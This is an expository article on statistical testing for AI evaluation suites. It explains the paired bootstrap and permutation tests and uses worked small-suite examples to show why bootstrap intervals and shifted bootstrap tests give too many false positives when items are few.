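# Resampling tests on small evaluation suites and their false positives

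## Evaluation scores as samples, and how resampling works

An evaluation suite is a set of prompts or tasks used to score an AI model, most simply by the share it passes. To compare two models, researchers run both on the same suite and subtract one score from the other. Part of the difference is luck, because other prompts of the same kind would have given different scores. Resampling methods estimate how large that part might be. A computer redraws or relabels the existing results thousands of times and recomputes the difference each time. Researchers use the spread of these recomputed differences to estimate how much the difference would vary with new prompts.

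The bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods*, draws new samples from the original one. The older permutation test shuffles the labels that tie each result to a model. Neither needs a formula for the score's sampling distribution, so the same few lines of code work for a pass rate, a median or a less common statistic, which explains much of their appeal. But both use only the sample at hand, and a few dozen prompts may represent the wider population poorly. A resampling test can then produce false positives.

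### How common small suites and missing statistics are

Suites of that size are common. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, list several that matter for frontier models: AIME, with 15 competition mathematics problems; MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning contests; and LiveBench, with an average of 55 examples per task. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, but they fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems each. Cost is a large part of the reason. Annotating one suite of 510 legal contracts cost about $2 million, according to the same paper. When Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed the bootstrap for comparing translation systems, a test set of 300 sentences counted as small.

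Most benchmark papers report no measure of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 16.0% (about 71 papers) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo (2026) cites this figure in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* as the share of over 400 papers that report any statistics.

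The 2026 figure covers only papers from academic conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it excludes benchmarks that companies release on their own. The coding also involved judgement. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement across all the review's questions averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true share could well be some points higher or lower, but only a very large error would mean that most papers use statistics. The figure means that readers often cannot tell whether a reported difference is noise. It does not mean that every reported difference is noise, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, rightly cautions.

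### The suite as a sample

A team runs a model on forty coding prompts to learn how it will do on coding tasks in general, and that aim makes the suite a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard form of this idea for language models, which treats the questions as if they had been drawn at random from a "super-population" of infinitely many unseen questions of the same kind.

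On this view, a model has a *true pass rate*, the share of the whole population of items that it would pass, which no one observes. An *estimator* is a rule for guessing this rate from results, here the number of items passed divided by the number of items. An *estimate* is the value the rule gives on one suite. If a model passes 7 of 10 items, the estimate is 70%, but ten other items might have given 50% or 90% with no change in the model. The observed pass rate is a *plug-in estimator* because it applies the definition of the true pass rate to the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities.

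Miller splits the variance in a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the suite and a part that comes from the model's randomness in answering them. If the model's pass rates on the questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance and the randomness of the answers for the other two thirds. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the variance from randomness. Four answers per question halve the total variance, but no number of repeats can remove the third that comes from the choice of questions.

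Evaluators can choose whether to treat their questions as a sample from a super-population. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly the questions in the suite, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of the questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a team that will only ever use its forty prompts, but most claims about models extend beyond the questions tested.

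A more awkward problem with the sampling view is that few suites are random samples. Bean and colleagues also describe test items as a sample from a much larger conceptual set, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. A resampling interval measures the error from drawing items at random. If the prompts lean towards one kind of task, the error can be much larger, and resampling the same prompts will not reveal it.

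### The vocabulary of error

The *bias* of an estimator is its average over repeated samples minus the true value. If models A and B each pass half of all prompts, the true gap between them is zero. If their successes are also independent, the absolute difference between their scores on ten prompts averages 17.6 percentage points, because it can never be negative. As an estimator of the true gap, it therefore has a bias of 17.6 points. The signed difference, A minus B, is unbiased because its positive and negative values cancel on average over many suites.

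*Variance* measures how far an estimator scatters around its average, and its square root is the *standard error*. If the true pass rate is p and the n items are independent, the observed pass rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.7, the standard error is 14.5 points on ten items and 1.4 points on a thousand.

The remaining terms concern tests, and one example serves for all of them. Call an item *discordant* if one model passes it and the other fails, and suppose that two models have exactly ten discordant items between them, nine of which went to model A. The *null hypothesis* is that the models do not differ in the respect tested, so that each discordant item was equally likely to go either way. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Of the 1,024 ways ten fair coins can fall, 22 give a split of 9–1 or worse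 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.021. (It is not the probability that the models are equal, a common misreading.)

A simple rule is to report a difference whenever the split is at least 9–1. The *false positive rate*, or Type I error rate, is how often a rule reports a difference when the models do not differ. For this rule it is 2.1%, below the usual *nominal level*, or stated rate, of 5%. Loosening the rule to 8–2 raises the rate to 10.9%. *Power* is how often a test reports a difference that does exist. If A would truly win 80% of discordant items, the 9–1 rule detects the difference 38% of the time.

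The corresponding measure for intervals is *coverage*, the percentage of repeated samples whose interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. In simulations of suites with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from the usual normal-curve formula had 92.5% coverage.

### The paired bootstrap on ten items

Here are invented results for two models on ten items, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

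| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| A − B | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +30 points |

The paired bootstrap runs as follows.

1. Draw ten items at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw.
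2. For every item drawn, copy the results of both models together.
3. Compute A's pass rate minus B's on this new set.
4. Repeat many times, say 10,000, and sort the differences.
5. Read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The range between them is the *percentile interval*.

One resample might consist of items 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Item 5 appears three times, items 3 and 6 are missing, and A leads by 40 points. Any given item is absent from about 35% of resamples. Davidson and MacKinnon (2005) point out in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* that the procedure gives each observed item probability 1/n and requires the items to be independent draws from one distribution. Items that come in related groups need different treatment.

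The table is small enough to calculate the probability of every resampled difference exactly, without simulation. The percentile interval runs from −10 to +70 points, which includes zero, and A does no better than B in 11% of resamples. The 30-point lead could therefore easily be due to chance.

The procedure varies only which items are selected, keeping the number of items, the recorded results, and the pairing of the two models' results on each item fixed. The pairing matters because some questions are hard for every model, so the two models' scores tend to rise and fall together across items. Miller shows that taking the difference on each item removes this shared variation from the comparison. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

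### The paired permutation test on the same items

A permutation test asks what the difference would look like if the names "A" and "B" meant nothing.

1. For each item, toss a fair coin. On heads, swap the two models' results on that item; on tails, leave them.
2. Recompute the difference in pass rates.
3. Repeat, and find the share of differences at least as large, in either direction, as the observed 30 points. That share is the p-value.

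*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a comparison of classifiers for Reddit comments, applies this coin-flip scheme to 900 items, which is too many to try every combination of swaps. Ten items have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that tries every combination when a suite has 12 items or fewer.

In the table, swapping labels changes nothing on the five items where the models agree, so the five discordant items give only 32 distinct patterns. Twelve of these produce a gap of 30 points or more in either direction. The p-value is therefore 12/32 = 0.375, which means that labels assigned by coin toss would produce a gap at least as large as A's lead more than a third of the time.

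This procedure keeps the ten items and the pair of results on each fixed, and varies only which model gets which result. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007) note in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* that the permutation test therefore doesn't need to assume the items were drawn at random from a population, while the bootstrap does. Permuted differences are centred around zero and bootstrap differences around the observed 30 points, so a researcher who wants a bootstrap p-value first has to shift the bootstrap differences to centre them on zero, the difference expected under the null hypothesis.

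The two methods often agree in practice. Smucker and colleagues compared two search systems with scores on 50 topics and an observed difference of 0.052 in average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks relevant documents. Of 100,000 random relabellings, 1,380 gave a difference at least that large, a p-value of 0.0138. A bootstrap shifted to centre on zero gave a p-value of 0.0107. Over 18,820 pairs of systems, they found little practical difference between the two methods. These were real systems whose true differences nobody knew, so the agreement could not show that either method had the right false positive rate.

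### Simulation noise and sampling error

Bootstrapping the same table with different random numbers gives slightly different answers. This is *simulation noise*, and more resamples reduce it. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates that if the exact one-sided p-value is 2.5%, about 15,000 resamples give a 95% chance that the simulated value lands between 2.25% and 2.75%. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more in borderline cases. For permutation tests with random relabelling, Hesterberg adds one to both the count of extreme results and the number of resamples, because the observed labelling is itself one of the possible ones. Without that correction, a simulation can return a p-value of zero, even though the exact p-value is always above zero.

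Using too few resamples can reduce a test's power. Davidson and MacKinnon show that when the simulated statistics follow exactly the same distribution as the real statistic under the null hypothesis, a test with 99 simulations can keep its false positive rate at exactly 5%, but it has less power than one with 199.

Resampling does not reduce *sampling error*, the gap between the suite and the population. For the ten-item table, the bootstrap standard error of the difference is about 20 points. With 10,000 resamples, the simulation noise in the average of the bootstrap values is 0.2 points. A million resamples would reduce that noise to 0.02 points, but the standard error would still be about 20 points. Halving it would take about forty items.

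Ideally, one would measure how much the difference varies by drawing thousands of new suites from the population. Nobody can do this, so the bootstrap draws from an estimate of the population, ordinarily the sample itself. Hesterberg describes this as an extension of the plug-in principle, in which the analyst substitutes an estimate for an entire distribution rather than for a single unknown number. The resampled differences therefore centre on the observed difference, which is not necessarily the true one, and their spread reflects only the variety within the suite.

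Changing one item in the table can change the conclusion. Item 8 is the only one that B passes and A fails. If one in ten prompts in the population is of this kind, a random suite of ten will contain none of them 35% of the time. Replacing item 8 with a prompt that both models fail produces such a suite, and A then leads by 70% to 30%. No resample can include an item on which B wins, because the suite has none. The percentile interval becomes +10 to +70 points, which excludes zero, so a researcher who relies on it reports a real difference. The permutation test on the same ten results gives a p-value of 0.125. This interval is also calculated exactly, which is equivalent to using infinitely many resamples, so simulation noise does not affect the result.

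## What makes a resampled distribution a valid null

When model A wins four of ten items, loses none and ties on the rest, the bootstrap percentile interval excludes zero, but the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.125. One reason is that the bootstrap differences describe the uncertainty around the observed lead, whereas a p-value needs a null distribution. Using the bootstrap differences as a null distribution requires recentring them at zero and making an assumption about how they would spread if the models were equal.

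### Hall and Wilson's two guidelines

*Two Guidelines for Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing* (Hall and Wilson, 1991) gives two rules. The first is to resample in a way that reflects the null hypothesis, even when the data look nothing like it. The paper's example has twenty temperature readings with a mean of 454.6°C and tests whether the true mean is 440°C, a difference of 14.6 degrees. A naive test measures how far each resampled mean lies from 440. This gives a 5% cut-off of 21.0 degrees, so the test does not reject the hypothesis. Measuring the distance from the observed mean of 454.6 instead lowers the cut-off to 7.4 degrees, and the test rejects the hypothesis.

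The naive test fails because resampled means cluster around the observed mean, so their distances from 440 cluster around 14.6. That is the distance being tested, so it can never look extreme. In the ten-item table where A leads by 30 points, the same mistake would be to count the resamples in which A leads by 30 points or more. That share is 60%, and the equivalent share would still be above half if A led by 90 points. Hall and Wilson note that as the truth moves further from the null hypothesis, the power of such a test falls to the nominal level or below. The mistake causes more missed differences than false positives.

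Subtracting the observed value from the bootstrap values does not always produce a valid null distribution. One example uses data from 27 cancer patients to test whether a measure of cell activity predicts remission. The likelihood ratio statistic was 8.3, below the 5% cut-off of 13.1 given by the centred bootstrap values, which suggests no effect. A more careful analysis found an effect significant beyond the 1% level. When an effect is real, this statistic varies more than it would under the null hypothesis, and centring does not remove the extra spread.

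Their second guideline is to use a *pivotal* statistic where possible. Davidson and MacKinnon define a pivot as a statistic that has the same distribution, at any given sample size, for every population that satisfies the null hypothesis. A raw difference in pass rates is not a pivot. For two equally good models and a suite of 50 items, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points if the models are discordant on 10% of the population's items, and 10 points if they are discordant on half. A 10-point lead would be surprising only in the first case, and the researcher has just the same 50 items to judge which case applies.

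The usual remedy is to divide the difference by its standard error. If d is the observed difference and s its estimated standard error, the researcher computes t = d/s and compares it with the values of t* = (d* − d)/s*, where d* and s* come from each resample. Because s* varies between resamples, the values of t* reflect uncertainty about the spread as well as the difference.

Hall and Wilson say that this second guideline brings the false positive rate closer to its nominal level and has no direct effect on power. It matters mainly for borderline results, and following it did not change the conclusion in the temperature example. They allow exceptions for statistics whose standard error is hard to estimate, such as correlations. The standard error can also be a problem on small pass/fail suites, where a resample may contain only items on which the models agree, which makes s* zero and t*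 undefined.

### Three procedures and when they agree

Three procedures are common in language research. Below, d is model A's score minus model B's on the suite, d* is the same difference in a resample, and R is the number of resamples. The formulas assume that A scored higher.

1. The *shifted bootstrap* subtracts m, the average of all the d*, from each of them, so that they centre on zero. The one-sided p-value is the share of resamples with d* − m ≥ d, and the two-sided p-value is the share with |d* − m| ≥ d.
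2. The *doubling rule*, from Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, takes as its one-sided p-value the share of resamples with d* ≥ 2d.
3. The *sign check* uses the share with d* ≤ 0. A 95% percentile interval lies above zero when this share is below 2.5%. Koehn uses a looser threshold and concludes that one system is better if it wins 95% of the resamples.

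The shifted bootstrap checks whether d* − m ≥ d, and the doubling rule checks whether d* ≥ 2d, so they are the same one-sided test when the average resampled gain, m, equals the observed gain, d. For a score that is an average over items, m and d are equal apart from simulation noise. For other scores, they can differ because the estimator is biased. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, reproduced in O'Connor's *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (2018), that their rule assumes m equals d and that a badly behaved metric may need a further correction.

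The sign check agrees with the doubling rule if the bootstrap distribution is symmetric, because zero and 2d are equally far from d. The distribution is nearly symmetric for the original ten-item table, where A wins four items and B wins one. In that case, 10.9% of resamples are at or below zero, and 10.5% are at or above 60 points (2d).

### Where they part

Now suppose that a suite has 50 items, of which A wins four and B wins none. A leads by 8 points. A resample cannot contain fewer than zero of A's wins, but it can contain many more than four, so the bootstrap distribution has a short left tail and a long right one. Exact calculation puts 1.5% of resamples at zero and 4.4% at 16 points or more. The methods described so far then give these answers:

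| Method | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Sign check, share doubled | 0.031 |
| Shifted bootstrap | 0.059 |
| Doubling rule, share doubled | 0.088 |
| Pivotal statistic, share with \|t*\| ≥ \|t\| | 0.088 |
| Pivotal statistic, twice the smaller tail | 0.011 |
| Paired permutation test | 0.125 |

The percentile interval runs from +2 to +16 points, so it shows a difference at the 5% level, but the shifted bootstrap does not. If the skew ran in the other direction, the doubling rule would favour A instead. If a suite grades answers out of 10, and A scores 1 point higher than B on 46 items and 5.25 points lower on four, the two tails swap: 4.4% of resamples lie at or below zero and 1.5% at or above twice the observed lead.

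The two pivotal rows use the same resamples and differ only in how they treat the tails. Both count the 1.5% of resamples with s* = 0 as extreme values on the low side. MacKinnon (2006), in a later survey also called *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, expects the version based on absolute values to be more reliable under the null hypothesis unless the sample is large. Here that choice alone moves the p-value from 0.011 to 0.088, so it is better to make it before looking at the results.

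The permutation test gives the largest p-value because it randomly assigns signs to the four nonzero differences, and all four signs match one time in eight. The shifted bootstrap moves the sample without changing its shape. Subtracting 8 points from every item leaves four items with a difference of +92 points and 46 with −8, values that no pass/fail item can have. It also keeps all four wins on one side, although two equal models should win about equally often.

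The shift method assumes that the bootstrap distribution and the null distribution have the same shape and differ only in location. *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* (Riezler and Maxwell, 2005) quotes a textbook warning by Noreen about this assumption. If the shapes differ, a test may reject the null hypothesis for that reason alone, even though the expected difference is zero.

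A shifted bootstrap distribution can have the wrong spread as well as the wrong shape. If the models disagree on a share q of the items and A leads by d, the item differences have variance q − d², which the bootstrap reproduces. If the models were equally accurate but disagreed just as often, the variance would be q. In the ten-item suite with four wins for A and none for B, q and d are both 0.4, so the variance is 0.24 instead of the 0.40 implied by the null hypothesis. The shifted distribution's standard deviation is therefore about 23% too small.

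Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues defend the symmetry assumption with the central limit theorem, because the average of many independent items is close to normally distributed and so close to symmetric. They add that this may fail for small test sets. For pass/fail comparisons, the number of discordant items matters more than the length of the suite, since items on which the models agree contribute no difference. If two models disagree on only four of fifty items, only those four carry any information about which model is better.

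A researcher can check the symmetry by comparing the share of resamples at or below zero with the share at or above 2d. If the two shares lead to different conclusions, the data are too skewed for the sign check to stand in for a test under the null hypothesis. Agreement does not show that the sign check is reliable, because both shares come from the same resamples and reflect the same narrow spread. In the ten-item suite with four wins and no losses, the shares are 0.6% and 1.2%, which both suggest a real difference, but the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.125.

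### Ties and the choice of direction

The treatment of ties, which are frequent when scores are counts of passes, can change the result as much as the choice of procedure. In resamples of the original ten-item table, A is ahead in 89.1%, B is ahead in 4.4%, and they tie in the remaining 6.5%. Under Koehn's rule, A counts as better only if it wins 95% of resamples, which it does not. *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2014) gives the same rule as pseudocode that counts only the resamples in which A loses. A loses 4.4% of them, so under the pseudocode it counts as better at the 5% level.

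The doubling rule has the same weakness. Its original form counts only resamples strictly above 2d, which gives a p-value of 0.037 for this table, while counting ties gives 0.105. These rules originated with translation scores, which have many decimal places and rarely tie, so the distinction made no practical difference there. On a small pass/fail suite, the safe choice is to count ties against the model that is ahead.

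A one-sided test at 5% has a 5% false positive rate only if the researcher chose in advance which model to test as the better one. Koehn's rule can declare either system better, and Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues order each pair so that the observed gain is positive. When two models are equal, each has about a 5% chance of passing such a test, so a researcher who tests whichever is ahead will report a difference about 10% of the time. Doubling the one-sided p-value corrects this.

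### When a simulated test is exact

Some simulated tests have a false positive rate exactly equal to their nominal level, α. Davidson and MacKinnon call these Monte Carlo tests and give two conditions. The statistic must be a pivot, meaning that its distribution is the same for every data-generating process that satisfies the null hypothesis, and α(R + 1) must be a whole number, where R is the number of simulated samples. The simulated data must also satisfy the null hypothesis.

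The proof is an argument about ranks. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed statistic and the R simulated ones are R + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Leaving ties aside, the observed value is equally likely to be the largest, the second largest, or to take any other position. Let r be the number of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. The observed value then ranks r + 1 out of R + 1, and the p-value is

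p = (r + 1)/(R + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, this p-value is equally likely to be 1/(R + 1), 2/(R + 1), and so on up to 1. With R = 999 and a nominal level of 5%, the test rejects when the observed value is among the top 50 of the 1,000 values, which happens exactly 5% of the time.

The simpler formula r/R ignores the observed value's own place in the ranking. With R = 100, a test that rejects when r/R is at most 0.05 rejects for any r from 0 to 5. These are six of the 101 possible positions, so the false positive rate is 5.9%. With R = 1,000 the rate is 5.1%. At the usual 5% level, counting the observed value matters mostly when R is small.

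An ordinary bootstrap test does not meet these conditions, and adding one to r and R does not make it exact. It draws its simulated suites from an estimate of the population, so the simulated statistics do not follow quite the same distribution as the real one. MacKinnon points out that for statistics that become pivotal in large samples, this discrepancy disappears as the sample grows, but not as the number of resamples grows. A permutation test avoids this problem for pass/fail results. Once the number of discordant items is fixed, the distribution of A's share of them under the coin-flip null has no unknown parameters, and the permutation test draws from that distribution if the results are exchangeable.

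### How the bootstrap spread through machine translation

Koehn needed a test for BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. BLEU is computed over a whole test set, not averaged over sentences, so the textbook formulas for averages do not apply. To check whether the bootstrap could replace them, Koehn compared nine pairs of systems on test sets of 100 to 3,000 sentences and took their scores on 30,000 sentences as the truth. Of 394 conclusions with a stated confidence between 95% and 97.9%, 98% were correct.

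That result is weaker support than it appears, because all nine pairs truly differed, by 0.5 to 5.1 BLEU points. The experiment therefore could not measure how often the method reports a difference between equal systems. It could only count conclusions in the wrong direction, which are rare when the true differences are large. For the closest pair on 100-sentence sets, Koehn's method gave correct conclusions 7% of the time and wrong ones 2% of the time, so about two in nine of its conclusions were wrong. Koehn suggested that 100 sentences might be too few.

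Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran a similar check on parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. They treated a corpus of 24,000 sentences as the population and drew test sets of 1,600. In 92% of the 942 comparisons with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06, the system that did better on the test set also did better on the whole corpus. Like Koehn's figures, this is the share of correct conclusions, not a false positive rate, and it depends on how different the systems were to begin with.

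Riezler and Maxwell tried to measure false positives directly. They built variants of one translation system that should have been equivalent and compared five pairs with two tests. The bootstrap gave p-values from 0.013 to 0.039, and the permutation test, which they call approximate randomization, gave p-values from 0.025 to 0.079. Researchers widely cited the result as evidence that the bootstrap finds differences too readily.

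Graham and colleagues later found an error in the published procedure. The procedure took the absolute value of each resampled difference before subtracting the mean, so no value below the mean could count as extreme. This made the bootstrap one-sided in effect, while the permutation test was two-sided. Doubling the bootstrap p-values removes the gap between the two tests' p-values, and in two of the five comparisons the bootstrap value becomes slightly larger than the permutation value.

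Graham and colleagues used human ratings to decide which translation systems were better, then applied Koehn's method, the shifted bootstrap and the permutation test to all 66 pairs of 12 Spanish-to-English systems. At the 5% level, the three tests reached the same conclusions for each of four metrics. When the test set is large and the scores are close to continuous, the choice of test hardly matters, as the central limit theorem would suggest. The experiment doesn't show whether this also holds for a suite of forty pass/fail prompts.

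The blog post *Statistical significance testing* described Koehn's bootstrap as still the most popular test in the field. Its author applied the test to two translation models that differed only in their random seed, and the result was that one was better, with p = 0.03. This may not be a false positive, because training with another seed can produce a model that really is slightly better or worse. The bootstrap tests whether two particular trained models differ. Testing whether one training method is better than another involves a separate null hypothesis and takes several training runs for each method.

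### The 2019 simulation of false positives

Measuring a false positive rate requires many suites on which the true difference is known to be zero. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, simulated such suites. They took pairs of search systems from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and fitted a statistical model to each pair's scores. The model kept the two systems' tendency to do well or badly on the same topics but gave both the same distribution of scores, so the true difference was zero. They used it to generate new sets of 25, 50 or 100 topics, repeating this 1,667,000 times for each combination of topic count and quality measure. They used five quality measures and applied five significance tests each time. Together with a second set of simulations to measure power, the study produced about 500 million p-values.

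With 50 topics, the t-test and the permutation test kept to their nominal levels. The shifted bootstrap did not:

| Nominal level | t-test and permutation test | Shifted bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, two-sided | 5% | 5.9% |
| 5%, one-sided | 5% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.4% |

The excess shrank as the number of topics grew. It is small in absolute terms, but at the 1% level it means 40% more false positives than the nominal rate. Most of it arises because the shifted bootstrap breaks Hall and Wilson's second guideline. The bootstrap distribution has the right centre, but the method does not divide by a standard error, so it ignores uncertainty about the spread. For normally distributed differences on 50 topics, a slightly too narrow null distribution would by itself give two-sided false positive rates of about 5.8% at the 5% level and 1.4% at the 1% level, almost exactly what the simulation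 found. The t-test divides by the standard error, and its rates were correct.

The shifted bootstrap also detected real differences slightly more often than the t-test and the permutation test, especially on small sets. Urbano and colleagues don't consider this an advantage, because the test also reports more differences that don't exist. Even a test with the right false positive rate can mislead when its power is low. With 50 topics and a true gap of 0.01 in average precision, the t-test found a significant difference only 9.5% of the time, and in about 7% of those cases the worse system scored higher.

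Smucker and colleagues found little practical difference between the bootstrap and the permutation test on real systems. In a follow-up, the same group found that the tests agreed less on smaller samples and that the bootstrap tended to produce small p-values. Urbano and colleagues later controlled whether the null hypothesis was true, so they could show that this tendency produces false positives. They recommended dropping the shifted bootstrap, using the t-test for differences in average scores, and keeping the permutation test for other statistics. The bootstrap remains available in machine translation, where SacreBLEU, a widely used scoring program, has offered both bootstrap resampling and approximate randomization, a permutation test, since version 2.0.

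## Why bootstrap intervals are too narrow with few items

Urbano and colleagues found that the shifted bootstrap produces slightly too many false positives. This excess grows as the suite shrinks, and percentile intervals have the same problem. The bootstrap underestimates how much the score varies between suites and makes no allowance for the error in that estimate, so its interval can be too narrow even for an unbiased estimate such as a difference in pass rates.

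Such intervals still appear in new work. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives 95% percentile intervals from 10,000 resamples for all its results, including those on a set of 45 questions from the science benchmark GPQA. It correctly notes that smaller sets give wider intervals, but the intervals don't widen enough.

### The variance factor

Let x₁ to xₙ be the differences between two models' scores on n items, and let x̄ be their average. The usual estimate of the variance of x̄ is s²/n, where s² is the sum of the squared distances (xᵢ − x̄)² divided by n − 1.

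The bootstrap arrives at a different number. Each draw picks one of the n observed differences with probability 1/n, so the variance of a single draw is the same sum of squares divided by n. Averaging n independent draws divides this by n again. The result is

bootstrap variance = ((n − 1)/n) × (s²/n).

The items in a sample tend to lie closer to the sample average than to the true average, so dividing by n gives a variance that is too small on average. The usual formula corrects for this by dividing by n − 1. The bootstrap can't make this correction because it treats the sample as the whole population. Hesterberg calls the result *narrowness bias*.

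On its own, the effect is small. In the ten-item table where A leads by 30 points, the bootstrap standard error is 20.2 points, 5% below the 21.3 points from the usual formula. With 100 items, the shortfall is 0.5%.

The shortfall in the standard error can be much larger when a researcher resamples within small groups, because n is then the size of each group. A British government department that Hesterberg taught wanted to bootstrap a survey on welfare cheating with two people in each group, which would have made the standard error 29% too small. In an evaluation suite with three items per category, resampling each category separately would make the standard error 18% too small, however many categories there were.

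### The missing t correction

A larger problem is that a standard error estimated from a few items is uncertain. Some suites happen to contain items with similar results, which makes the standard error far too small. A t interval allows for this by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, 2.26 for ten items and 2.09 for twenty.

Unlike the t interval, the percentile interval isn't widened to account for estimating the standard deviation from few items. For symmetric data, it is close to x̄ ± 1.96 bootstrap standard errors. Those standard errors are also smaller than the ones in the t interval, because the bootstrap variance divides by n instead of n − 1. Together, these two differences make the percentile interval 18% narrower than the t interval with ten items and 9% narrower with twenty.

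If the differences are normally distributed and the true difference is zero, x̄ divided by s/√n has a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The percentile interval excludes zero when this ratio is beyond 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n) in either direction. With ten items the cut-off is 1.86, which gives a false positive rate of 9.6%. With twenty items the cut-off is 1.91 and the rate is 7.1%. Most of the excess over 5% comes from the missing t correction, since the rate at ten items would still be 8.2% with the right variance.

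Real scores are not normally distributed, so the calculation needs checking. Arawjo simulated pairs of equally good models with continuous scores between 0 and 1, using many score distributions, some of them heavily skewed or with two peaks. The average false positive rates of the bootstrap were almost the same as the calculated ones:

| Items | Calculated for normal data | Simulated, continuous scores |
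|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 5.5% |

These are averages over all the distributions, and the rate in the worst single setting was 13.3%. Strong skew also makes the t interval less accurate. For data from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, Hesterberg found the t interval more accurate than the percentile interval up to 34 items and less accurate beyond that. Many people use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones, but Hesterberg considers this backward.

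### Random seeds in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem before language-model evaluators did. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error, and the result of a training run depends on its random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. Researchers therefore train each algorithm several times and compare the averages. Each run corresponds to a test item, and researchers once typically used five runs per algorithm.

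*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two sets of runs of the same program on a simulated running task, with five seeds in each set. The 95% bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points of reward, and a t-test gave p = 0.031. Both results were false positives.

One such result could be bad luck, so Colas and colleagues tested how often it happens. They took 42 runs of a single algorithm on one task and repeatedly split some of them at random into two groups of equal size. With five runs per group, the bootstrap reported a difference about 10% of the time and the t-test slightly more than 5%. The exact rate may differ for other algorithms or tasks. But for normally distributed scores, the variance factor and the missing t correction predict a rate of 11.8% with two groups of five, which is enough to explain the excess without anything specific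 to that task.

A year later, the same team extended the study in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019), using normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions as well as 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. When both groups came from the same normal or two-peaked distribution, the bootstrap's false positive rate stayed very high until each group had more than 40 runs. They raised their recommended minimum for the bootstrap from 20 runs to 50.

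With few runs, the bootstrap detects true differences more often than the t-test, largely because it reports differences too often, whether or not they exist. In the paper's power figures for a true difference of half a standard deviation, the bootstrap found a difference 20.6% of the time with five runs per group, compared with 10.6% for the t-test. With 100 runs per group, the figures were 94.7% and 94.3%.

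### Four wins and no losses

Hesterberg notes that the t correction does not apply to pass/fail results, because the pass rate determines the variance, so there is no separate spread to estimate. Bootstrap intervals for these results are still too narrow, because a small suite may be missing some kinds of item that exist in the population.

Suppose again that A wins four items and B wins none, but in a suite of 20, so that A leads by 20 points. B cannot lead in any resample, and the two tie only if all 20 draws miss the four items that A won, which has probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Since this is less than 2.5%, the percentile interval excludes zero, running from +5 to +40 points.

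The exact sign test, which is the permutation test applied to pass/fail results, gives a p-value of 0.125, the same as for the suites of 10 and 50 items. This is weak evidence that A is better.

Adding items on which the models agree doesn't change either conclusion. With four wins to none among n items, the share of resamples that show no difference is (1 − 4/n)ⁿ, which rises towards e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, as n grows. Because this share stays below 2.5%, the percentile interval is above zero whether the suite has 20 items or 2,000. The sign test needs six wins to none to reach significance at the 5% level (p = 0.031).

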